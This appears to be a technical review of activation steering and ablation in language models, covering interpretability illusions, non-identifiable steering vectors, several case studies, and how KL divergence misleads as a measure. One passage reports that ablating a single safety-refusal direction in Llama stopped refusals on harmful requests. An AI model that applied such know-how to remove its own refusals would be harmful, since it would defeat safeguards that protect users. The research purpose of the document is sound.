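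The residual stream gave much more consistent results. Every part of it can affect some later component, so the researchers defined the disconnected part as whatever could not be read by three attention heads that copy the right name. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention was most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where most injection and ablation experiments already take place, but they don't claim that this rules out the problem.

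An edit very similar to ablation can also depend on a disconnected part. ROME is a method that replaces a fact by slightly changing one weight matrix. In some MLP layers of the larger GPT-2 XL, the formula h − (h·v)v, with v allowed to have any length, closely reproduced ROME's effect. Removing the disconnected part of v almost completely stopped the edit from raising the probability of the false fact. This may explain why ROME can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it.

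### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the output of later weights, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

Their counterexample is the third entry of the small network, (0, 0, 1), which both sides accept as carrying the signal. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 using only the second part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the change of 4 remains, so the test that rejected the MLP direction would also reject the third entry.

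That 20% depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the true direction passes the test. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because the connected part of every direction in this network lies along (0, 2, 1). The objection therefore still applies in a different form, since the test cannot distinguish the two directions here.

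Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the difference in scores without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of about 50% is large for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues expect such directions to fail on other facts.

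The deeper disagreement is about which parts of a network count as real. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the small network puts the misleading direction in the role of the third entry. They still call such a direction misleading in real models because they see MLPs and attention heads as natural units, and think it unlikely that many MLPs contain strong signals that cancel out. Wu and colleagues would see such signals as a genuine discovery about the network. On either view, passing both tests doesn't show that v is the only direction that could have passed.

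### Different directions with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues more generally that injection cannot identify a unique direction. Injecting a small vector αv changes the next-token scores by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each entry of the activation on each score. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so injecting v + v₀ has approximately the same effect as injecting v. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many such vectors if there is one.

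The proof holds only for this linear approximation. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would need to have no effect on any prompt. Makelov and colleagues found that later components read the whole residual stream, which suggests that exact equivalents may be rare there, though approximate ones could still be common.

To estimate how many directions have no effect, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, though 200 prompts with one activation each could show variation in at most 199. A lack of variation shows that a direction is dormant on those prompts, but it doesn't show that the direction is disconnected. In the small network above, the second entry never varies, yet injecting along it changes the output.

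They also tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and politeness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the generated text for the trait. This changed the scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. In a separate test across different kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these larger differences to noisy classifiers.

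The αρ formula predicts small differences even if no direction is disconnected. When the added vector has the same length as v, the sum has a cosine of 0.71 with v but is 1.41 times as long, so injecting it pushes the activation along v by exactly the same amount as injecting v does. But ablating the sum would leave half of the component along v. The experiment is therefore better evidence that injection can work with an inexact direction than that the two directions are interchangeable.

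The outputs differed in their next-token scores. For formality in Qwen, the steering vector moved the scores by a distance of 44, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them a further 41. For truthfulness, the distances were 113 and 118. Replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the scores even more, as Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise, but the replacement also moves the activation about 1.41 times as far as the addition does. If every direction mattered equally, the addition would have about 0.71 times the effect of the replacement, and in Qwen the ratio was 0.67–0.73. Llama's ratios of 0.47–0.68 are somewhat better evidence for their claim.

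Another comparison was between steering with the mean difference and steering with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The effects differed little, even for sentiment in Llama, where the two directions had a cosine of −0.54. Steering with partly opposed directions would normally shift sentiment in opposite ways, so one possible explanation is that neither changed it much.

The weaker conclusion, that many different directions can pass the same injection test, is still well supported. Ablation can rule some of them out. In the small network, injecting (0, 0, 1) or (−1, 0, 1) has the same effect on the output, because the output does not depend on the first entry. Ablating (0, 0, 1) reduces the output to zero, but ablating (−1, 0, 1) does nothing, because the activation (x, 0, x) has no component along it. Ablation does not rule out the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), because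 ablating it also reduces the output to zero.

Narrowing the candidates further requires evidence about which parts of the network write to a direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence for their residual stream direction in GPT-2 small. The attention heads known to supply the position of the repeated name wrote to the direction, and the heads that copy the correct name were sensitive to it.

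## Experiments in which the two tests came apart

Experiments on real models have found disagreements like most of those derived above. But in nearly every case the two tests also used different prompts, layers or measures of success, so more than one explanation fits the results.

### Ablation works, injection does not

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied how language models answer yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Some questions included a fictional premise that contradicts common sense, such as smoking preventing lung cancer. On 80 of these, the models gave the answer that follows from the premise only 35.0–52.5% of the time, but a linear probe on the last token's activation recovered that answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The activations seemed to contain the right answer, so Ding and Zhang tested whether Qwen2.5-7B used it.

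They learned a direction from questions that agree with common sense. They paired each question, such as "Does smoking cause lung cancer?", with one that swaps the cause and the effect, and subtracted one question's activation from the other's. The direction they learned accounts for the largest share of these differences.

The ablation test measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions for the two questions in each of 30 pairs, before and after projecting out the direction at layer 27 of 28. (The divergences described earlier compare a model with and without an intervention, whereas this one compares two prompts.) A large drop means that the model's predictions no longer distinguish the two questions.

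| What they removed | Change in the divergence |
|---|---|
| Direction learned from commonsense questions | −96.3% |
| Direction learned in the same way from nonsense questions | −31.7% |
| Linear information about the label, using LEACE | −21.6% |
| Random direction | +0.7% |

In the injection test, they shifted the activation's component along the direction by up to two standard deviations, towards values more typical of commonsense questions. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from no change. They warn that a larger sample or a larger shift might have revealed an effect.

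Replacing the whole activation did change the answers. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions with fictional premises that the model had answered wrongly, and replaced the last token's activation at layer 27 with the activation from a matched commonsense question. The model then answered 57.1% of the questions correctly, a much higher rate than with the control replacements.

The answer may depend on the direction together with something else in the activation, which would explain all of these results. But replacing the whole activation is weak evidence for this. At most one layer remains after layer 27, so copying the activation there comes close to copying the other question's answer.

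The two tests could also disagree because they use different measures. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.8 on one question and 0.6 on its reversal. If ablation brings both to 0.7, the divergence falls from 0.09 nats to zero, but the model still answers "No" to both. The ablation would pass its test without changing any answers, while the injection had to change answers to pass. Accuracy can also miss an effect, because the right answer is "Yes" for 47.5% of the questions with fictional premises, so a push towards "Yes" on all of them would correct some answers and make others wrong.

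The direction may also partly encode the format of the question. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label they used for their probe was partly confounded with format, and a probe fitted to one wording transferred poorly to others. If the direction partly encodes which of the two words comes first, removing it would give later computations more similar inputs for the paired questions, but pushing activations along it would not necessarily change the answer.

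Applying both interventions to the same questions and measuring the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" would remove the difference in measures. Varying the answer format would also help. When the model had to choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one from effect to cause, it scored 98.8%, compared with 26.3% on the ordinary question. If subtracting the direction lowered the score on the arrow question, that would suggest the model uses the direction there but not when it answers "Yes" or "No".

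### Injection works only on some prompts

An injection can also fail in an experiment that has no ablation to compare it with. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, learned directions from a model's own yes-or-no answers. They prefixed many inputs with the same question, such as whether an object can be found in the desert, and recorded the shift it caused in each input's final-layer activation. To get the direction, they subtracted the average shift for inputs that drew a "no" from the average for those that drew a "yes".

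Researchers tested each direction by injecting it at the final layer while asking the same question about 12 neutral objects, such as a piano. Directions for three concepts each changed 11 or 12 of the answers to "yes". The injected vector had to be 0.3 times the length of a typical activation in Gemma-2-9B, and about the same length as a typical activation in Llama-3.1-8B.

A fourth direction came from asking whether a text was a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to a model in text the model reads. (The term is unrelated to injecting a direction.) Adding this direction changed none of the answers on 12 neutral prompts in either model.

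LeVi and colleagues suggest that the model's "no" is harder to change on this question. The injection may have raised the odds of "yes", but not enough to change the answer. Comparing the log-odds of "yes" before and after the injection would test this.

The direction may simply have been poor, though. When LeVi and colleagues added the average shift to activations recorded without the question, the result was still 90–97% as far from the activations with the question as before. For the concept questions, the figure was 59–83%. The question about attacks therefore affected different prompts in different ways, and one vector could not capture much of its effect. The model's answers to it were also hard to predict from the activations. A classifier ranked a random "yes" input above a random "no" input only 60–66% of the time, compared with at least 94% for the concepts. (The comparison is not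 quite fair, because the classifier for attacks had to generalise to datasets that were absent from its training.)

The successful injections are also less informative than they look. At the final layer, the added vector acts almost directly on the scores for the next token, because no layers follow. A direction learned there from "yes" and "no" answers may mostly encode "yes". When the model instead wrote freely about neutral objects, injecting the same directions added at most two mentions of the concept across 12 prompts. LeVi and colleagues attribute this to the change of format, but a direction that mostly encodes "yes" would also explain it. Injecting the desert direction while asking about the ocean would help distinguish the two explanations.

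The choice of prompt matters even for a vector that carries a more general concept. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors with what they call concept vectors in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Both kinds of vector are sums of attention head outputs, recorded while the model read worked examples of a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. For a function vector, they used denoising to choose the heads that did most to restore the correct answer. For a concept vector, they chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same task whether the examples were in English, another language or multiple-choice format.

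The heads that represented the task most consistently were almost entirely different from the heads that denoising identified as causes of the answer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads of each kind had none in common.

Injecting a concept vector had little effect on prompts without examples, but it worked when the prompt already contained examples of the task. Opiełka and colleagues gave the models three examples of one task, such as antonyms, followed by two of translation from English to French. The unmodified models usually answered in French. After the word "salty", for example, Llama-3.1-70B gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" only 2%. Injecting the concept vector for antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 percentage points.

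The function vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points, but only when it came from prompts in the same format. A function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. The concept vector from those prompts still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. Function vectors had larger effects than concept vectors when the formats matched, but were less consistent across formats.

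Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task and that concept vectors can only strengthen one already under way. That would be a joint requirement, but a threshold could also explain the results, because the researchers measured the change in probability. Raising "sweet" from 2% to 51% increases its log-odds by about 4. If "sweet" had started at 0.01% on a prompt without examples, the same increase in log-odds would have raised it to only 0.5%, and the vector would have seemed to fail.

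They also suggest that concept vectors could belong to a backup circuit. Ablation could test this. If the suggestion is right, ablating the concept heads should have little effect while the function heads are intact and a larger effect once the function heads are removed.

### Injection works, ablation is weak

Wang and colleagues compared how many directions injection and ablation each need to control refusal. They called a behaviour controllable with t directions if both interventions improve as the number of directions rises to t and then level off. They tried one, two, three and five directions, learned from 200 pairs of examples in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

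For safety refusal, each pair consisted of a harmful request and a harmless one. A single direction was enough for both tests, and injecting more directions brought little improvement.

For refusal in general contexts, each pair consisted of two responses to the same harmless question, one refusing and one helpful. The tests disagreed in Llama. When directions were learned with one of the three methods, the benefit of injecting more of them levelled off beyond three, but ablating even five did not reliably stop refusals. In Qwen, ablation did affect refusals, but it also made many responses incoherent, which Wang and colleagues counted as failures.

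They interpret this as evidence that general refusal has a more complex geometry than safety refusal. But one of their comparisons suggests that the general-refusal directions they learned did not capture what the model was using to refuse. They tested ablation on four sets of 50 prompts, one of which contained ordinary harmful requests with no instruction to refuse. In Llama, ablating the single safety direction stopped refusals on these requests, but ablating up to five general-refusal directions did not.

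The training examples may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues recorded the activations for general refusal at the end of a response that had already refused or helped. The resulting directions may therefore encode what refusing text looks like rather than what causes the model to refuse. Injecting such a direction could still produce a refusal, but ablating it would leave the cause of refusal in place.

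Wang and colleagues also tuned injection more than ablation. For injection, they tried many layers and strengths and kept the combination that worked best on separate prompts. For ablation, they used the middle third of the layers by default. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two results, although ablation with the same default worked for safety refusal.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found ablation too weak and doubled it. They were investigating whether language models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or high price. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of the sentences' grammar and morality had a correlation of only 0.05. But Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings had a correlation of more than 0.4 with the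 human moral ratings, so the model tended to give lower grammar ratings to sentences about immoral actions.

To test whether a moral direction caused this, they took the mean difference between 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones. Ordinary ablation of the directions did not reliably pass their validation tests, such as whether removing the moral direction made the model's moral ratings less accurate. They switched to "double ablation", which subtracts twice the component:

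h → h − 2(h·v)v

This reverses the sign of the component instead of setting it to zero. In the three-entry example, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 3), so the component goes from 2 to −2 and the activation becomes (−0.4, −2.2, 3). Its length stays at √14, whereas an ordinary ablation would shorten it and a later rescaling would then amplify what remained.

Cho and colleagues applied double ablation to one layer at a time. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, it did lower the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings, from 0.92 to 0.68. The damage was fairly specific, since double ablation had no consistent effect on ratings of unrelated properties, such as the sizes of animals.

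Ordinary ablation may have looked so weak because its effect was measured with correlations. Suppose the model adds two moral signals of equal strength, one along v and one elsewhere, and the rating also contains noise with half the standard deviation of either signal. The correlation with the true moral value is 0.97. Ablating v removes half of the moral signal, but the correlation only falls to 0.89, because the ratings still rank most sentences in the right order. Double ablation reverses the signal along v, so the two signals cancel and the correlation falls to zero. It can therefore have a large effect even if the model could do fairly well without v.

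Later layers might also have rebuilt the concept after an ordinary ablation at a single layer. Double ablation would then work better because the reversed signal opposes the rebuilt one. These results don't show whether later layers rebuilt the concept or a second signal was there all along, but ablating v at every layer could help distinguish the two.

Double ablation of the moral direction also made Qwen2.5-7B better at estimating the value of objects mentioned in the sentences, raising the correlation with actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. It improved the model's grammar ratings too when applied in the middle layers. Cho and colleagues attribute the grammar improvement to the removal of moral information, but reversing a component does not remove information, since a later layer could recover the original value by changing the sign. The improvement could instead come from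 the reversed signal cancelling moral information elsewhere in the activation. Under either explanation, the moral direction affected ratings that should not have depended on it.

Double ablation also makes a very large change. If the component averages 15 on moral sentences and 12 on immoral ones, double ablation moves the moral average from 15 to −15, which is ten times the contrast of 3 between the two averages. A more controlled alternative is to reflect each sentence's component around the overall mean of 13.5, which swaps the two averages and so moves each by only 3.

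Ablation can also have a weak effect because the direction is confounded. This probably happened with refusal in Gemma-2 in *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, the comparison of steering with ablation described earlier.

### Both work, but unequally

Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions is easier to interpret because both tests used the same kind of prompt. He also injected the direction at several positive and negative strengths, which gives one of the dose curves in the crossed design. The table shows how many of the 50 test prompts led the model to ask a clarifying question.

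| Injection strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 43 |

Jalal-Kamali summarises this as driving the behaviour from 0% to 86%, but those are the rates at the two extremes of injection, and the rate without injection was 40%. A generic disturbance is unlikely to explain the change, because the responses stayed fluent at both extremes and positive and negative injections had opposite effects.

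Ablation also reduced the behaviour, but less than the strongest negative injection did. With the direction learned from one half of the prompts, 14 of the 50 test prompts stopped producing a clarifying question and two started, leaving nine that produced one. When he swapped the halves, 18 stopped and none started, leaving five.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that the two interventions changed the activations by different amounts. Ablation left nine clarifying questions out of 50, close to the eight that remained at α = −3, so it may have been equivalent to a fairly small negative injection. The comparison is rough, because he ablated at all 80 layers and injected at only one. Measuring the component along v on each prompt would be a better test. If the prompts that still drew clarifying questions after ablation had the smallest components, the ablation probably changed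 them too little.

The direction was also imprecise, and we can estimate by how much. Suppose the two halves of the data give the directions

v₁ = ρc + √(1 − ρ²) u₁ and v₂ = ρc + √(1 − ρ²) u₂

Here c is the axis the two directions share, and u₁ and u₂ are errors perpendicular to c and to each other. The dot product of the two directions is therefore v₁·v₂ = ρ². Jalal-Kamali measured a cosine similarity of 0.82 between his directions, so ρ² = 0.82. By the formula in the previous section, ablating either direction would leave 1 − 0.82 = 18% of the component along c. This figure may underestimate how much of the concept itself would remain, because a confound present in both halves would count as part of c.

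He also used ridge regression to fit directions to the labelled activations. These directions separated new prompts about as well as the mean differences did, but those from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. By the same estimate, ablating one of them would leave 71% of the shared component. Jalal-Kamali did not report ablating them, but the comparison shows how two directions could predict a behaviour equally well and give very different ablation results.

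The dose curve is also asymmetric. Subtracting 3 removed 12 clarifying questions, while adding 3 produced only five more. The S-shape of a probability curve does not explain the gap, because it remains in log-odds, which fell by 1.25 with subtraction and rose by 0.41 with addition. A joint requirement might explain it, since a small push towards asking for clarification may not be enough when a prompt has nothing to clarify. But with only 50 prompts, some of the asymmetry could be chance.

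The remaining clarifying questions could have come from a second route that does not depend on v. Their disappearance at α = −12 does not rule this out, because adding a large negative multiple of v can cancel a contribution from elsewhere. One way to check would be to ablate v, learn a new direction from the prompts that still draw clarifying questions, and ablate both.

The control shows that ablation can change a response's text without changing the model's behaviour. Ablating a random direction altered 42 of the 50 responses in one split and 44 in the other, but it changed whether the response was a clarifying question in only four cases in the first split and none in the second. The model always chose its most likely next token, so a tiny shift could change one close choice and then the rest of the response. Ablating the learned direction altered all 50 responses in both splits, so counting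 altered responses would have shown little difference between the learned direction and the random one.

### The cases compared

The table includes safety refusal as an example of agreement.

| Case | Injection | Ablation | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about causes, Qwen2.5-7B (Ding and Zhang) | Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points | Divergence between paired questions fell by 96.3% | Different measures, low power, a confound with question format, or a joint requirement |
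| Whether a text is an attack, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B (LeVi and colleagues) | Changed 0 of 12 answers | No comparison | Poor direction, or a dose below the threshold |
| Concept vectors, Llama and Qwen models (Opiełka and colleagues) | Worked when the prompt already contained the task, but had little effect without examples | No comparison | Threshold or joint requirement |
| General refusal, Llama-3.1-8B (Wang and colleagues) | Gains levelled off beyond three directions | Ineffective even with five directions | Directions that encode refusing text, a second route, or unequal tuning |
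| Moral value, Qwen2.5-7B (Cho and colleagues) | No comparison | Unreliable at normal strength, effective at double strength | A second signal, rebuilding, or a measure insensitive to partial removal |
| Refusal and sycophancy, several models (*A necessity check for linear safety probes*) | Subtracting the direction reduced the behaviour | Depended on the model and on how the researcher learned the direction | Confounds in the direction, or self-repair |
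| Clarifying questions, Llama-3.3-70B (Jalal-Kamali) | From 40% to 86% at α = 12, and to 0% at α = −12 | From 21 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 | Smaller dose, imprecise direction, or a second route |
| Safety refusal, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B (Wang and colleagues) | One direction was enough | One direction was enough | The tests agree |

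## What a KL divergence can and cannot show

Ding and Zhang measured a KL divergence for their ablation and accuracy for their injection, which made it hard to tell whether the two tests had really disagreed. Measuring the KL divergence between the unmodified and modified next-token distributions in both tests would not necessarily solve this. An injection and an ablation that matter equally can have very different KLs, because the KL grows with the square of the dose and also depends on how certain the model was beforehand.

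### The KL from a small dose

Let c be the dose, which is α for an injection and −(h·v) for an ablation. Moving the activation by cv changes the score of each token x by some amount δ_x. If we put the new scores into the softmax, and the result into the KL formula, we get

D_KL(p ‖ q) = ln( Σ_x p(x) exp(δ_x) ) − Σ_x p(x) δ_x

The second term is the average change in score, weighted by the original probabilities. When the changes are small, the first term is approximately that average plus half the variance of the changes. The averages cancel, so the KL is about half the variance. This makes sense, because if every score changes by the same amount, the variance is zero and the softmax output stays the same.

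A small dose changes every score in proportion to c, so the variance is proportional to c². Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive the result in the form

D_KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly the next-token distribution responds to a small movement of the activation in any direction. The response along v is vᵀFv, which equals the variance of the score changes per unit of dose.

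Doubling the dose therefore quadruples the KL, and reversing the sign of the dose leaves the KL unchanged. In the earlier example with mean components of 15 and 12, injecting one contrast is a dose of 3, while ablation on the average concept prompt is a dose of −15. If F were the same on both prompts, the ablation would produce 25 times the KL of the injection.

F usually differs between prompts. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Shafran and Geva found that the output was sensitive to only a few directions at a time. The median effective number of these directions was 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. The directions also varied from prompt to prompt, so the same dose along v can produce a large KL divergence on one prompt and almost none on another.

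### The effect of the starting distribution

F depends on the prompt partly because the prompt affects the model's probabilities before the intervention. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and an intervention changes the score of one of them by 1.

If that token starts with a probability of 0.5, raising its score by 1 increases the probability to 0.73, and the KL is 0.120 nats. Lowering the score by 1 gives the same KL. If the token starts at 0.99, lowering its score by 1 reduces the probability only to 0.97, and the KL is 0.007 nats. The same size of change in score produces a KL 17 times larger in the first case only because the prompts give the token different starting probabilities.

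This matters when the neutral prompt is open-ended and the concept prompt makes one continuation nearly certain. An injection into the neutral prompt can then look much stronger than an ablation from the concept prompt, even if v has the same influence on the scores in both. The bias can also go the other way, because an injection may look weak only because the neutral prompt made the concept word unlikely. For example, adding one unit to the score of a token with probability 0.01 gives a KL of only 0.007.

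### Where the approximation fails

Shafran and Geva compared the formula's predictions with measured KLs for 64 random directions at 14 doses from 0.3 to 128, and found close agreement. But they used only neutral prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that the formula works for ablations of learned directions on concept prompts.

The two-token example shows how large the errors can be:

| Starting probability | Change in score | Approximate KL | Exact KL |
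|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | +8 | 8.00 | 3.31 |
| 0.99 | +1 | 0.0050 | 0.0037 |
| 0.99 | −1 | 0.0050 | 0.0070 |
| 0.99 | −8 | 0.32 | 3.35 |

At a starting probability of 0.99, the sign matters even for a change of 1. For a change of 8, the approximation is more than twice the true KL with one sign and about a tenth of it with the other. The approximation holds only for small changes, and the true KL can be larger or smaller, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*.

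In a real network, the scores don't keep changing in proportion to the dose either. Inside the flat region described earlier, F is small, so the formula underestimates the KL of a dose large enough to leave that region. At very large doses, the output stops depending on the dose and the KL levels off. The KL at one dose is therefore a poor predictor of the KL at another, especially when the second dose is an ablation several times the size of the contrast.

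### No sign and no content

A KL value doesn't show whether an intervention produced more of the concept or less of it. If concept words start with a total probability of 0.5, raising it to 0.6 and lowering it to 0.4 both give a KL of 0.02 nats.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found the same ambiguity in a real model. They injected a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats. The injection raised the score of the desired answer relative to the alternative by 4.23, while the opposite vector, scaled to the same KL divergence, lowered it by 3.90.

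Shafran and Geva's analysis explains what the KL leaves out. Let P be the total probability of the concept words. For a small positive dose,

change in P ≈ √(2 × KL) × √(P(1 − P)) × r

where r is the correlation between being a concept word and gaining in score, weighted by the original probabilities. It ranges from −1 to 1. The KL determines only the first factor. With a KL of 0.02 and P = 0.5, the concept's probability could change by anything from −10 to +10 percentage points.

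They measured all three factors for 50 concepts on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. The intervention raised the concept's probability 84% less when only the first factor was low than when all three were high, and 95% less when only P(1 − P) was low. When r was low, an injection could lower the probability of its own concept.

One of their examples shows that the position with the largest KL can be the wrong place to intervene. They injected a direction for green at different positions in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The next-token distribution was most sensitive to injection at the last position, where r was 0.14, but the estimated effect on the probability of "green" was 3.2 times as large when they injected at the word "green", where r was 0.88.

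The KL also doesn't show whether an injection made the model express the concept or just damaged its output. Suppose an injection moves half of the probability to a token that previously had almost none, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The KL is about 0.69 nats whether that token is "volcano" or a stray bracket.

*FishBack* (2026) partly solves this by dropping the concept words, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and computing the KL on those. If the concept is volcanoes, this off-target KL is zero when "volcano" gains the probability and about 0.69 when the bracket does. The off-target KL still doesn't show whether the concept words became more or less likely.

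A small KL is easier to interpret than a large one. By Pinsker's inequality, no word or set of words can gain or lose more than √(KL/2) in probability. If the KL at a position is 0.0002 nats, none of these probabilities changed by more than one percentage point. KL is therefore a good measure for showing that an intervention barely changed the model's predictions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for comparing a model's full output rather than its performance on one task, since it penalises deviations in either direction.

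### Forward and reverse KL

The usual convention, which Luo and colleagues follow, puts the unmodified distribution p before the modified distribution q. This gives the forward KL, D_KL(p ‖ q). Entesari and colleagues use the reverse KL, D_KL(q ‖ p), because they want to limit how far the modified model departs from the original on text the modified model generates. For small doses the order hardly matters, because both have the same quadratic approximation.

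For large doses, using the same order of KL divergence for injection and ablation puts them on different scales. Suppose an injection raises a concept word's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, and an ablation on another prompt lowers it from 0.5 to 0.001, while the other words keep their relative proportions. The ablation exactly reverses the injection's change in probability, but the forward KL is 0.69 nats for the injection and 2.76 for the ablation. The reverse KL swaps these numbers. Averaging the forward and reverse KL gives 1.72 nats for both.

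The forward KL is large when an intervention nearly eliminates words that were likely before, while the reverse KL is large when it makes very unlikely words likely. If the injected word had started at a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the forward KL would still be 0.69, but the reverse KL would rise from 2.76 to 6.2. The reverse KL is therefore better for detecting strange text after an injection.

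### One token, a whole response and the average prompt

Many experiments measure the KL only at the first token of the response, which can miss the behaviour. If the model starts both its refusals and its helpful answers with "I", an intervention can change which one it writes without changing the first token's distribution. Conversely, an intervention that replaces "Sure" with "Certainly" can produce a large KL at that token without changing anything important.

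The KL for a whole response is the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over the responses the first-named model might write. A KL of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 200 tokens, so totals for responses of different lengths aren't comparable. In the forward KL, the unmodified model writes the responses. If the modified model goes wrong only after mentioning a volcano, and the unmodified model rarely mentions one, the forward KL will mostly leave out the problem. The reverse KL includes it, because the modified model writes the responses.

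Dividing the total KL by the number of tokens makes responses of different lengths easier to compare but can hide a large effect at one position. A KL of 2 nats at one token and zero at 99 others averages 0.02 nats. Shafran and Geva found that the KL from an injection at one position fell considerably at later positions, so averaging over more text can make the same injection look weaker. Luo and colleagues avoided this variation by using 16 tokens for every direction they compared.

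Averaging the KL over prompts can also be misleading. If an ablation has a KL of 0.01 nats on nine prompts and 3 nats on the tenth, the mean is 0.31 but the median is 0.01. The mean could be misread as a moderate effect on every prompt, when the output barely changed on nine of them. This is especially likely with ablation, because it changes activations more on prompts with a large component along v, and the KL grows with the square of that change.

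Averaging a signed measure can also hide variation. Luo and colleagues' direction raised the average score by 4.23 over 128 test items, but the score fell by 1.5 or more on at least seven of them. Showing each prompt's result next to its dose would reveal both problems.

### Signed alternatives

The simplest alternative is a signed logit difference, the score of a word that expresses the concept minus the score of one that doesn't. Like the log-odds in the earlier threshold example, it shifts by the same amount for a given change in scores, whatever the starting probability, so it is a better common scale for injection and ablation than the KL.

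A logit difference covers only the chosen words. If an intervention raises both their logits equally, the difference stays the same even if every other word becomes much less likely. Reporting the off-target KL as well would reveal that change.

Changing from logits to probabilities can also change which part of the network seems to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The last token of the subject's name looked considerably more important when measured by the probability of the answer than by the logit difference.

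A behaviour rate, such as the share of responses that refuse, is closest to what most people want to know. But it captures only effects that cross a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if several components contribute to an answer, a rate may show an effect only for the one that happens to push the answer over the threshold. Estimating a rate precisely also takes many prompts. With 50 prompts and a rate of 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

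Ding and Zhang's measure, the KL between the model's predictions for two paired prompts, shows whether the predictions move closer together or further apart, but it also depends on the starting distribution. Suppose the model answers "No" with a probability of 0.73 on one question and 0.50 on its reversal, and an ablation raises these to 0.99 and 0.97. The KL between the two predictions falls by 94%, from 0.111 to 0.007 nats. But the log-odds of "No" still differ by about 1, so the ablation made the model more confident on both questions without removing the distinction between them.

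### A signed score that follows the answer label

A signed score can also measure the wrong thing. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an injection favours the meaning of an answer or just the letter next to it. The paper tested four models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on scenarios from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting.

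Each direction was the mean difference in activations between scenarios with two different labels, such as expected and taboo. The activations came from just before the answer, on prompts where A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A direction from taboo to expected could therefore raise the score for "expected" either by representing that judgment or by favouring C over A.

They then reassigned the letters and kept the direction, layer, position and dose the same. For each assignment they measured two changes in log-probability. One compared the letters that originally stood for the two labels, and the other compared the letters that now stood for them. The table shows averages over the models and three directions, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

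| Meaning of A / B / C | Change that followed the original letters | Change that followed the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

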